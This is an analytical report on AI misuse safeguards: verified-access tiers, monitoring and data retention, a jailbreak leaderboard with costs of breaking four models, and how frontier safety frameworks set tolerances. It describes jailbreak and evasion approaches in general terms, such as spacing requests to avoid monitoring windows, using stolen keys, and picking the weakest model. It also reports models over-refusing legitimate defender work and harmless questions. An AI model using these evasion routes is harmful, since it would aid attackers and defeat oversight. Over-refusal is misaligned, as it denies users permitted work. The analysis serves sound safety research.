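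Approved customers can still be blocked. In the July version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved ones. Approval can also leave the safeguards on the newest models unchanged. OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue customers and reduces refusals only for Red ones.

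Tests suggest that the lower tiers stay strict about attacks. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, five times each, under the safeguards for different tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards for unverified users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Defense Access blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a 67.6% success rate without safeguards.

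OpenAI's figures show a similar gap. According to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on offensive cybersecurity requests, including bypassing logins. It answered 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and about 2% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialized model, answered 57.3%.

Neither test measures how much the lower tiers help defenders, because the tasks were attacks that those tiers should mostly block. To measure that, the companies would have to report how often their models refuse work such as analyzing malware or reconstructing a break-in, before and after a customer is approved. The results are clearer for the Red Team tier, where Anthropic's classifiers do very little to stop an approved team from hacking someone, so safety depends on choosing the right people and watching what they do.

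Verification for biology is at an earlier stage. Customers whom Anthropic approves for cyber work still face its biology safeguards. Anthropic is developing a separate program with the US government that gives life scientists access to Mythos-class models. It enrolled the first participants in August, and said on September 1 that it expected to open enrolment soon. OpenAI limits its equivalent program to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls. Its models give these institutions more detailed answers to dual-use questions. Independent biologists can't join OpenAI's program, although independent security researchers can apply for Blue.

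### Monitoring and stored data

A developer can block less if monitoring can catch misuse afterwards. But it has to store conversations to find patterns across them. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. A classifier that sees one conversation at a time could easily pass both.

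Many businesses had used AI models under zero data retention, in which the developer discards each exchange after processing it. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 ended that option. The company had predicted in a risk report, which Channel Insider quotes, that the change would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

The prediction was right. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that regulated companies understood the security argument but couldn't use the models. Storing sensitive data with Anthropic meant notifying their own customers, rewriting contracts and meeting internal storage rules. Many also must follow rules about who may read legal documents or drug-safety reports, and those rules didn't allow Anthropic's reviewers to read them. Help Net Security adds that Anthropic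 never explained why it needed 30 days in particular.

OpenAI responded first, on August 19, with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previewed Private Safety Processing. This looks for misuse across related interactions. Anthropic followed on September 1 with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, after consulting more than 100 companies, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important.

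Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can store the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic for signs of hacking, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. It sends any warnings to the customer, which has to provide staff to investigate them. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer. Anthropic doesn't say how long the window is, so outsiders can't judge whether an attacker could escape notice by spacing out requests.

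OpenAI's version also allows storage on the customer's systems. The main difference is that OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal without seeing the prompts or answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers if it notifies them in writing. It then keeps encrypted logs itself, which its staff read only if the law requires it.

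Anthropic's design works well when someone steals a bank employee's password, because the bank can recognize the theft and has a strong reason to stop it. It works less well if the person who handles the warnings is misusing the model, or if the whole company is a front. OpenAI would at least receive a signal in those cases.

Anthropic also lets eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the system it is building becomes generally available, which had not happened by the start of December. For those customers, Anthropic has given up the stored data that it says effective detection requires.

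The gap extends to verified access. In April, Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations with zero retention. Organizations with an exemption can now combine verified access with zero retention for internal work. An approved red team at such an organization could therefore face almost no blocks and leave no stored data with Anthropic. OpenAI seems stricter, since it instructs GPT-6 Cyber projects with zero retention to make sure that Private Safety Processing is running. Anthropic may be right that large banks watch their own staff closely, but its safeguards then depend on how well each bank does this.

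### The calculation with two groups

The invented service from earlier receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. If a false refusal costs $1 and the average missed attack does $10,000 of harm, the stricter setting is the better single threshold for all customers.

Now suppose that verified customers make 1% of the requests. They work on malware and exploits, so they get 20% of the false refusals at either threshold. Let v be their share of the false refusals that the looser threshold would avoid, u their share of the malicious requests, and K the daily cost of running the verification program. Giving only the verified group the looser threshold pays when

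u × M × ΔD × A + K < v × (N − M) × ΔF × B.

If one malicious request a day comes from a verified account, u is 0.01. The left side is then $400 plus K and the right side is about $6,600, so separation lowers the total cost if the program costs less than about $6,200 a day. The table does not include K.

| Policy | Harmless requests blocked per day | Attacks missed per day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
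| Looser threshold for everyone | 5,000 | 5 | $55,000 |
| Stricter threshold for everyone | 38,000 | 1 | $48,000 |
| Stricter for the public, looser for verified customers | 31,400 | 1.04 | $41,800 |
| Stricter for the public, no classifier for verified customers | 30,400 | 1.99 | $50,300 |

The looser threshold for verified customers would still be worthwhile, before counting K, if they sent 16 malicious requests a day. Removing their classifier would be worthwhile only if they sent fewer than about 0.77 a day on average. The vetting for a tier like Red Team Access therefore has to be about 20 times as good as the vetting for a moderately looser tier. It may have to be even better, because an insider with professional skills could do more than $10,000 of damage with each request.

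Giving verified customers their own threshold also changes the best threshold for everyone else. Without those customers, the stricter threshold blocks fewer harmless requests for each attack it stops, so it becomes worthwhile for the public at about $6,670 of harm per missed attack, down from $8,250. If each missed attack did $7,500 of harm, a developer with one threshold would choose the looser one, but a developer with a verification program would give the public the stricter one. A defender who couldn't get verified would then be worse off than without the program.

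### Who can't get in

Moussouris's complaint that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos has been less convincing since October, because even Defense Access includes Mythos models and individuals can apply. But CNA describes the eligible researchers as those with a record of reported vulnerabilities, which a student may not have.

Small testing firms face more paperwork. A firm without a recognized accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a client reference or report from the past year. A company with no security staff can hire an approved firm that uses Claude on its behalf. Anthropic doesn't yet let anyone sell a product that lets customers prompt the less restricted model themselves, and OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak customers pass their access on.

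Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the highest level, with the US government, so a power company in another country may need US approval to test its own grid with Claude. After the June order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5, such a company might reasonably prefer an open model.

Even a two-day approval is too slow for a company already under attack, so verified access helps in an emergency only if the customer applied beforehand.

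### Stolen accounts and insiders

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, and Anthropic says it has already seen attackers misuse enterprise customers' credentials. To limit how long a stolen key works, Anthropic requires defense customers to replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses to connect, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, they can't use such long-lived keys at all. Replacing keys helps, but an automated attacker could still do a lot in seven days, and each request made with a stolen key may look ordinary.

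An insider at a testing firm could misuse the firm's access without stealing anything. The developer can check that someone works for the firm, but the model can't confirm that the firm's client agreed to a particular test. The hacker in Lawfare's account exploited this gap. Background checks and limits on the number of users reduce how many people could do this, and stored data might help catch them later. Limiting the number of users may help less than it seems to, since one person running many agents could do serious damage.

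People can also gain access through intermediaries. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes researchers who hid their locations and aims. One used US-based servers from a region that Anthropic doesn't serve. Other requests came through a platform used by many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. These cases suggest why approving a platform is riskier than approving a laboratory whose staff the developer can identify. They aren't evidence that verification fails, because the report doesn't describe these people as verified users.

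### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful figures would be the rates of confirmed misuse among verified customers and among everyone else, broken down by tier. With u and v for each tier, anyone could repeat the calculation above using real numbers. Developers should also report how they discovered each case, because a low rate could just mean they weren't looking for misuse.

An outside auditor could estimate how often verified requests are malicious by checking a random sample. In the invented example, the looser threshold is worthwhile if the rate is below about one in 6,000. If the auditor checked 18,000 requests and found no misuse, we could be about 95% confident that the rate was below that level. Removing the classifier is justified only if the rate is below about one in 130,000, and showing that would require roughly 390,000 requests with no misuse. One insider might send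 hundreds of malicious requests in a single night, so the auditor should sample whole accounts over several months, though this would take more work.

The developer could test its vetting more directly by hiring people to apply with fake companies and borrowed credentials, much as Clymer and colleagues suggest testing identity checks. This would measure how many bad applicants get in. Another team could take over a consenting customer's account and see how long the developer or the customer took to notice, which would show how much an attacker could do before someone stopped them.

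An audit of stored requests would miss customers with zero retention. If those customers have more misuse than others, the published misuse rate will be too low, and nobody could correct it. Once Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is running, an auditor could examine the data on the customer's own systems if the customer agrees.

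## What level of jailbreak resistance have developers settled on?

Developers haven't settled on one level. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and broke two hundreds of times without ever breaking the other two. Models that anyone can download are even easier to break, because users can remove their safeguards. Resistance varies least in biology, where all four models FAR.AI tested were hard to break.

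### Four models under the same attacks

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. They assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

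The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical details that have few innocent uses, without mentioning a purpose, and the other half made the harmful purpose clear.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues dropped weak attacks in stages. For a given model and domain, an attack first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for that domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

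| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the red-teamer's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok in at least one domain. When Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once, while the other three models together answered two.

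The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 answers. It missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes.

This matters most in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any model. The judge missed a third of the real successes there. If it missed them evenly, an attack that always worked would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. The misses can't be quite that even, because expert-guided attacks on an older model, Grok 4.3, produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology. But some universal jailbreaks may still have gone uncounted because of the judge's errors. All four services blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before the model began to answer, which is better evidence than the random search result that developers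 have strengthened their defenses in biology.

Other companies' tests also find a wide range. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares 15 proprietary models and reports success rates between 8% and 88% for attacks spread over several messages. F5, which sells security products, placed Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in the August ranking in *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026).

FAR.AI promised to update its leaderboard with each major release, and the July results are already out of date. For example, they don't cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) describes as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability.

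### Where the dollar figures come from

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This implies that they spent about $3,700 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a lower figure, $24, for breaking Grok in the cyber domain alone.

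An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and an average can make a model look too easy to break if the jailbreaks are all near copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate. They imagined an attacker who picks attacks in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and runs a longer test of 103 requests on the promising ones. The expected cost is

c × (8 + 95 × s) × (V / W) × R.

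Here c is the average price of one attempt and s is the average chance that an attack passes the short test. V is the number of attacks in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and larger if they resemble each other. By this method, breaking Grok costs $102 to $206 and breaking Gemini costs $307 to $581, depending on the domain and excluding biology.

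If no attack works, W is zero and the formula gives no finite answer, so Timm and colleagues set W to about 3. By a standard statistical rule, if something never happens in a long run of trials, you can be 95% confident that the expected number of occurrences was at most about 3. So at most about 3 in 1,000 random attacks of this kind would work, and an attacker should expect to try at least 333 to find one that does, though a lucky attacker could need fewer. The figure of more than $14,200 is based on this calculation.

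This bound depends mostly on how long FAR.AI searched. It is $14,200 for Fable 5 in every domain and for Grok in biology, so it can't show which of them is harder to break. It also applies only to someone who searches the same pool of attacks in the same way.

FAR.AI claims that costs vary more than a hundredfold, but it compares the simple average for Grok with a lower bound from the longer formula. If the longer formula is used for both, the gap between Grok and the two strongest models is at least 139-fold in chemistry and 69-fold in cyber. Gemini's gap in cyber is at least 24-fold. These gaps are still large, and they could be much larger, since nobody knows how far above the bound the strongest models are.

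Different assumptions change the amounts but not the ranking. An attacker who skipped the short test would pay a median of $925 instead of $164 to break Grok, and $3,300 instead of $393 to break Gemini. All these sums cover only the price of using the models, not the attacker's time, and they apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

### What a skilled team can do

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, not ones that adjust to a model's responses, which Timm and colleagues expect to work better against the strongest models but cost more. The tests also covered ordinary chat requests, not agents, and didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The first version of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard also requires models to resist only fixed attacks of this kind.

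The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. In December 2025, Davies reported that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same comparison. The increase applied only to certain kinds of request. Davies's team needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content.

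In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that by May, Davies's team had also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in either of the OpenAI models it tested that summer. Evidently, a model can withstand 1,500 fixed attacks even though a good team can jailbreak a similar one within a working day.

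Six hours of expert work also costs much less than $14,200. Each member of a five-person team would have to charge more than $470 an hour to reach that sum. So anyone who reads the bound as the price of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5 is probably overestimating how secure those models are.

However, getting hacking tips from a model may fall well short of a universal jailbreak, and few attackers are as skilled as the institute's staff. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, estimates that jailbreaking OpenAI's and Anthropic's models takes a determined expert weeks of work. The published jailbreak times are too few, and cover too many kinds of request, to show whether resistance kept rising in 2026.

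### Do the more robust models refuse more?

Fable 5 refused a lot at launch. Gleave says it switched him to an Opus model when he asked how sake is fermented. If the other robust model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused as much, that would suggest this level of resistance requires a wide safety margin.

Developers' own figures don't show what level of jailbreak resistance the companies have settled on. Anthropic counts Fable 5's blocks by session but its weapons classifiers' refusals by query, and OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra's needless refusals with its predecessor's. FAR.AI complains that developers usually describe their safeguards by comparison with their own previous model, which doesn't help someone choose between companies.

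Timm and colleagues recorded how often each service blocked plain harmful requests before the model started answering. The ranges cover their two sets of requests.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81–100% | 0–3% | 81–94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97–100% | 0–3% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81–83% | 39% | 0% |

The filter in front of GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost no chemistry requests, yet none of the 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for the model in chemistry. The model's own refusals, or checks on its answers, must have prevented universal jailbreaks. Grok's filter blocked 39% of the chemistry requests, but breaking Grok in chemistry still cost only about $102. So a developer doesn't need a very broad filter in front of the model to resist these attacks, and a filter that blocks many requests may not be enough.

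Every request in that table was harmful, so none of these blocks was a false refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol's narrower filter probably blocks fewer harmless chemistry questions than Fable 5's, but the model might refuse those questions itself. The earlier study of 21 models found almost no correlation between the two errors, which also suggests that robust models needn't refuse more harmless requests.

FAR.AI could measure false refusals by sending all four models the same few hundred harmless questions from working chemists, biologists and security staff, in the same week as the attacks. Without those results, a model that refused every request would tie for first on the leaderboard.

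### Models anyone can download

FAR.AI left open-weight models off the first version of the leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them. Once a model has been downloaded, its developer can't put a classifier in front of it, ban an account or tighten a threshold.

Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Gleave says FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI used a jailbroken open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

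Security scores for these models can therefore mislead. F5 Labs (2026) gave the open-weight GLM-5.2 a security score of 46.58 in July, well above the 16.25 it gave Grok 4.3. But SpaceXAI can add safeguards to Grok for all its users at once, while anyone running GLM-5.2 can remove its safeguards. F5 Labs also scored GLM-5.2 within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability, so an attacker who switches from Claude to GLM-5.2 loses little capability.

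A developer can make an open model safer by keeping dangerous material out of its training data, so that a user who removes the model's refusals gets less dangerous information from it. Gleave says OpenAI did this for its open-weight gpt-oss models. He thinks it hasn't become standard because nobody wants to interfere with the most expensive stage of training. FAR.AI can test the method on a copy of a small model for about $100,000 a run, which any large developer can afford.

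### Why the levels differ

Google's and SpaceXAI's customers may tolerate fewer refusals, but that could explain only part of why the two companies' safeguards are weak. It could help explain weak cyber safeguards, since programmers pay well for coding agents, and Gleave points out that writing malware that hides deep in a computer is much like writing an ordinary driver. But Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers too. Few customers of any developer need help with radiological weapons, so a company that was lax only to please its customers would have been strict about them. Yet breaking Grok's safeguards on that topic cost about $136, and breaking Gemini's cost about $393.

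Engineering skill explains more, specifically skill at building safeguards. Davies found that a model's general capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic had deployed by May 2025 and OpenAI by July 2025. A company that started later could be just as competent and still be behind.

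Google and SpaceXAI seem able to protect biology, though. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the counts in the other four domains stayed similar or rose. Gleave says developers began with biology partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and partly because dangerous biology is easier to separate from harmless biology. In chemistry, international treaties already name the weapons, and the sensitive knowledge is manufacturing knowledge that ordinary industry also needs. That makes the separation harder, but Anthropic and OpenAI managed it well enough to withstand FAR.AI's attacks.

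Some improvements in jailbreak resistance take little skill. In Cisco's tests of Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on. Reasoning takes more computing power, so leaving it off may have been a way to save money.

Some direct evidence suggests that companies differ in how much risk they will accept. Gleave says that FAR.AI reported what it considered severe universal jailbreaks to one developer, which replied that fixing them was "not on our roadmap", while another developer treated the same kind of finding as a top priority. He doesn't name either developer.

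FAR.AI has also tested whether models will try to persuade people to commit crimes when no jailbreak is used. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT and Claude models improved after FAR.AI's August 2025 tests while Gemini got worse, though Google almost certainly has the researchers to fix this.

On the leaderboard, all four models refused every request that stated a harmful purpose when no jailbreak was used. Gleave says that with a jailbreak, these requests were barely harder to get answered than technical requests that hid their purpose. Developers may not bother to fix this because an attacker can reword the request, but he also suspects that some have not made an easy improvement.

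Priorities therefore seem to best explain the overall gap. Chemistry and cyber are harder to protect, which seems to help explain why the two companies with weaker safeguards protected biology first. Attack tests can't show why a company gives safeguards a low priority.

How fast a developer improves after bad results would help show whether those results came from a lack of skill or from its priorities. FAR.AI gave all four companies its findings before publication. Grok 4.7 High later ranked third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, with a security score of 93.31. If SpaceXAI went from the bottom to near the top in a few months, it could probably have done so earlier. But F5 uses different attacks, and part of the rise may come from the model's settings, so FAR.AI would have to repeat its own test on the newer Grok to confirm the improvement.

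### Why the weakest capable model matters most

An attacker who can switch models will use the cheapest one that can do the job. If model i costs C_i to break, and the job needs ability of at least q, the attacker pays

the lowest C_i among models with ability of at least q.

If all four models FAR.AI tested could do the job, an attacker would pay $58, based on FAR.AI's simple averages, to break the weakest one, SpaceXAI's. That price would stay the same even if Anthropic made Fable 5 cost a million dollars to break. If SpaceXAI matched Fable 5, the price would rise to $278, because Gemini would then be the weakest. The price would exceed $14,200 only if Google improved its model as well, and even then an attacker might be able to use an open-weight model after a few hours' work.

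How much a model's safeguards protect depends on q, the ability an attack requires. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 without safeguards wrote a working exploit about ten times as often as Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker who needs an exploit that only the best models can write gains little from jailbreaking a weaker one, and so has to get past the safeguards on Fable 5 until a less protected model catches up. Gleave thinks other developers are three to six months behind OpenAI, so strong safeguards on a leading model may protect against misuse of its newest abilities for about that long.

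An attacker acting on impulse may give up after one refusal rather than try another developer's model, so each developer's safeguards help against that person whatever its rivals do. Organized groups are more persistent. Gleave cites research from Cambridge that found the terrorist group Boko Haram uses language models to develop explosives and trains its members to jailbreak them. Once one member has found a model that can be jailbroken, the others don't need to search for one.

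Banning accounts could make the search for a jailbreak more expensive, but people can buy new accounts from resellers. Anthropic doesn't allow customers in China, for example, but Gleave says that everyone he knows there has a Claude account. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, so that each new account costs money but nobody has to prove their identity. If every banned account cost an attacker $100, losing 20 during the search would add $2,000 to the $58.

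Attackers can also use a public ranking to choose which model to try first. FAR.AI withheld the details of the attacks that worked, but just naming the two weakest models helps attackers. Publishing the ranking is worth that risk if it leads the developers to fix those models quickly. If they ignore it, its main effect will be to save attackers the time they would have spent trying Claude and ChatGPT first.

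Gleave doesn't expect a common minimum level of jailbreak resistance among American developers to end misuse. He thinks the remaining attackers would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

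## Do tolerated levels follow from catastrophic-misuse thresholds?

A developer uses a capability threshold to decide when a model needs strong safeguards. To decide how strong, it also needs a tolerance, a limit on how often the safeguards may fail or how easily an attacker may beat them, and the threshold doesn't determine that limit.

In principle, a developer could derive its tolerance for jailbreaks from the threshold. It would estimate the harm a model at the threshold could do, decide how much of that risk is acceptable, and work out how hard a jailbreak must be. Among the largest American developers, xAI came closest to publishing a numerical tolerance, but it didn't connect its number to any amount of harm.

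### What the frameworks require

Developers usually identify severe risks, set capability thresholds, test their models against those thresholds, and add safeguards when a model crosses one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced this approach in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks.

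| Framework | When the developer needs strong safeguards | How well they must work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make catastrophic weapons | At least as well as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model reaches "High" capability in a field such as biology | Well enough to sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm |
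| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model reaches a "critical capability level" | Well enough to make the risk acceptable |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model could significantly help carry out a catastrophic attack | Well enough to reduce the risk to "moderate" |
| xAI, August 2025 | The model has dangerous capabilities | It answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries |
| xAI, June 2026 | The model reaches a risk tier | Well enough to make the remaining risk acceptable |

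Some of these companies quantify harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition sets a threshold for severity but doesn't specify how likely OpenAI may allow such an event to become. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, similarly aims to show that misuse risk is "tolerably low" but gives no figure for that level.

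The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that all five companies had published and updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, but criticizes these for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

Anthropic's standard is more concrete than most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its existing protections against weapons misuse, which include classifiers, access controls, bug bounties and monitoring for new jailbreaks. However, this ties the minimum to what Anthropic could build in 2025, and the policy doesn't specify whether to measure robustness in hours, attempts or something else. The four worst attacks on a rebuilt version of the 2025 design took an average of 27 hours to find, so a system that took 28 hours to break might satisfy the policy.

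The policy also has a higher threshold, for models that could replace the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. These weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make models secure enough that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold, applied to more kinds of use. It may well exceed that minimum, but if it had derived the minimum from the possible harm, we would expect the minimum strength to be higher for the more dangerous weapons.

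The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also lets them set their own numerical thresholds. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, largely by what a model can do, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample based on a draft of the Code, defines its unacceptable-risk tier by the model's capability, not by how often its safeguards fail. A developer could follow that example without stating a limit on successful jailbreaks.

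### One answer in 20

xAI's number comes from xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August 2025. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the criterion as "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The post points out that xAI didn't disclose whether its model met this limit. In a version on another site, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* adds that xAI didn't specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks.

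That omission can determine whether a model passes. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 answered about 4% of the harmful requests without a jailbreak, which would have met the old limit. With a universal jailbreak, it answered at least 75% of the requests in a domain. FAR.AI and xAI used different requests, so these results don't show whether xAI met its own criterion.

Even if the limit covered jailbreaks, it would allow a lot of misuse. Suppose every attempt has an independent 1-in-20 chance of success and an attacker needs 20 different answers. The attacker would need about 400 attempts on average, which would take less than seven hours at one attempt a minute. They would still have to recognize good answers, and might lose some accounts.

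The failures may also cluster. If a developer tests a model on 500 restricted queries and it answers 24, it passes with a failure rate of 4.8%. Those 24 answers could be scattered fragments about unrelated weapons or most of the steps for growing one pathogen.

So a limit of 1 in 20 doesn't imply any particular level of risk. To calculate the risk, xAI would have needed to estimate how many people send such queries, what they can do with the answers, and how much damage they might cause. The same framework required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Both limits look more like convenient round numbers than calculated ones.

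The section on accepting risk in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, omits the old numerical limit. xAI now promises to consider the scale and probability of harm, allow for error, and make an overall judgment based on all its evidence. This is probably better than applying one rate to every restricted query, but a vague promise to keep the risk acceptable is even harder for outsiders to check than the old limit.

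### Working back from a limit on harm

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could derive a tolerance for jailbreaks from a limit on the expected harm a model may add, measured, for example, in deaths or dollars a year. After setting the limit, the developer builds a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model with its safeguards will stay below that limit.

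Their example concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Annual expected harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance that an attacker succeeds after spending time t. f(t) describes how much time different attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the chance that an average attempt succeeds, allowing for attackers who give up early.

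The developer calculates R once for a world without its model and once for a world with the model and its safeguards. The harm added by the model is

U = R_post − R_none,

and the developer needs U to be less than H. (The paper's printed formula for R_none uses the success curve for an unrestricted model, apparently by mistake.) Safeguards reduce U by slowing attackers down, so that more of them quit.

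Here is a simplified example in which every input is invented. An attacker has to finish a whole project before it can do any harm, and the model only makes the project faster. The chance that an attacker is still working after L months is e^(−L/m), where m is the average time before giving up. If s is the chance that a finished project works, annual expected harm is

a × s × D × e^(−L/m).

| Input | Invented value | How a developer might estimate it |
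|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (a) | 20 | Expert guess |
| Damage from a successful attack (D) | $10 billion | Expert guess |
| Chance that a finished project works (s) | 5% | Expert guess |
| Average time before giving up (m) | 3 months | Expert guess |
| Length of project without the model | 18 months | Expert guess, perhaps with experiments |
| Length with an unrestricted model | 6 months | Capability tests and expert judgment |
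| Dangerous answers needed | 160 | Expert analysis of the project |
| Time to jailbreak each answer | Varies | Red-team tests |
| Chance of a ban per answer | 5% | Safeguard tests |
| Time to replace a banned account | 10 hours | Separate tests of identity checks |

A 5% chance of losing ten hours to a ban adds an average of half an hour per answer. The attacker works 160 hours a month and needs 160 answers, so each extra hour per answer lengthens the project by a month. If each jailbreak also takes half an hour, the total is an extra hour per answer, and the project takes seven months instead of six.

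| Time to jailbreak each answer | Length of project | Attackers who finish | Expected harm a year | Harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards or bans | 6 months | 13.5% | $1,353 million | $1,329 million |
| 30 minutes | 7 months | 9.7% | $970 million | $945 million |
| 2.5 hours | 9 months | 5.0% | $498 million | $473 million |
| 5.5 hours | 12 months | 1.8% | $183 million | $158 million |
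| Model not available | 18 months | 0.2% | $25 million | None |

Making each jailbreak take 2.5 hours instead of 30 minutes halves the harm the model adds. If the developer had set H at $100 million a year, though, each jailbreak would have to take about 6.7 hours, so even 5.5 hours wouldn't be enough. The 6.7-hour figure is a tolerance derived from a limit on harm, and the developer could tighten its classifiers until a red team took that long per jailbreak.

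This calculation doesn't include false refusals. The developer learns how many there will be only after finding the classifier threshold needed to reach 6.7 hours. If customers wouldn't tolerate that many, the developer has to build a better classifier, restrict access to the model, or openly argue for a higher H. Under the expected-cost rule from earlier, the developer could instead accept some extra harm in exchange for fewer refusals.

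The answer of 6.7 hours depends on guesses about attackers. With 200 attempts a year instead of 20, the required time rises to about 10.5 hours. Doubling the attackers' average patience to six months has nearly the same effect. More patient attackers also do more harm without the model, but the model still needs stronger safeguards to keep the added harm below $100 million. The developer can't learn from red-teaming which assumptions are right, because red-teaming measures the safeguards and not the number or patience of real attackers.

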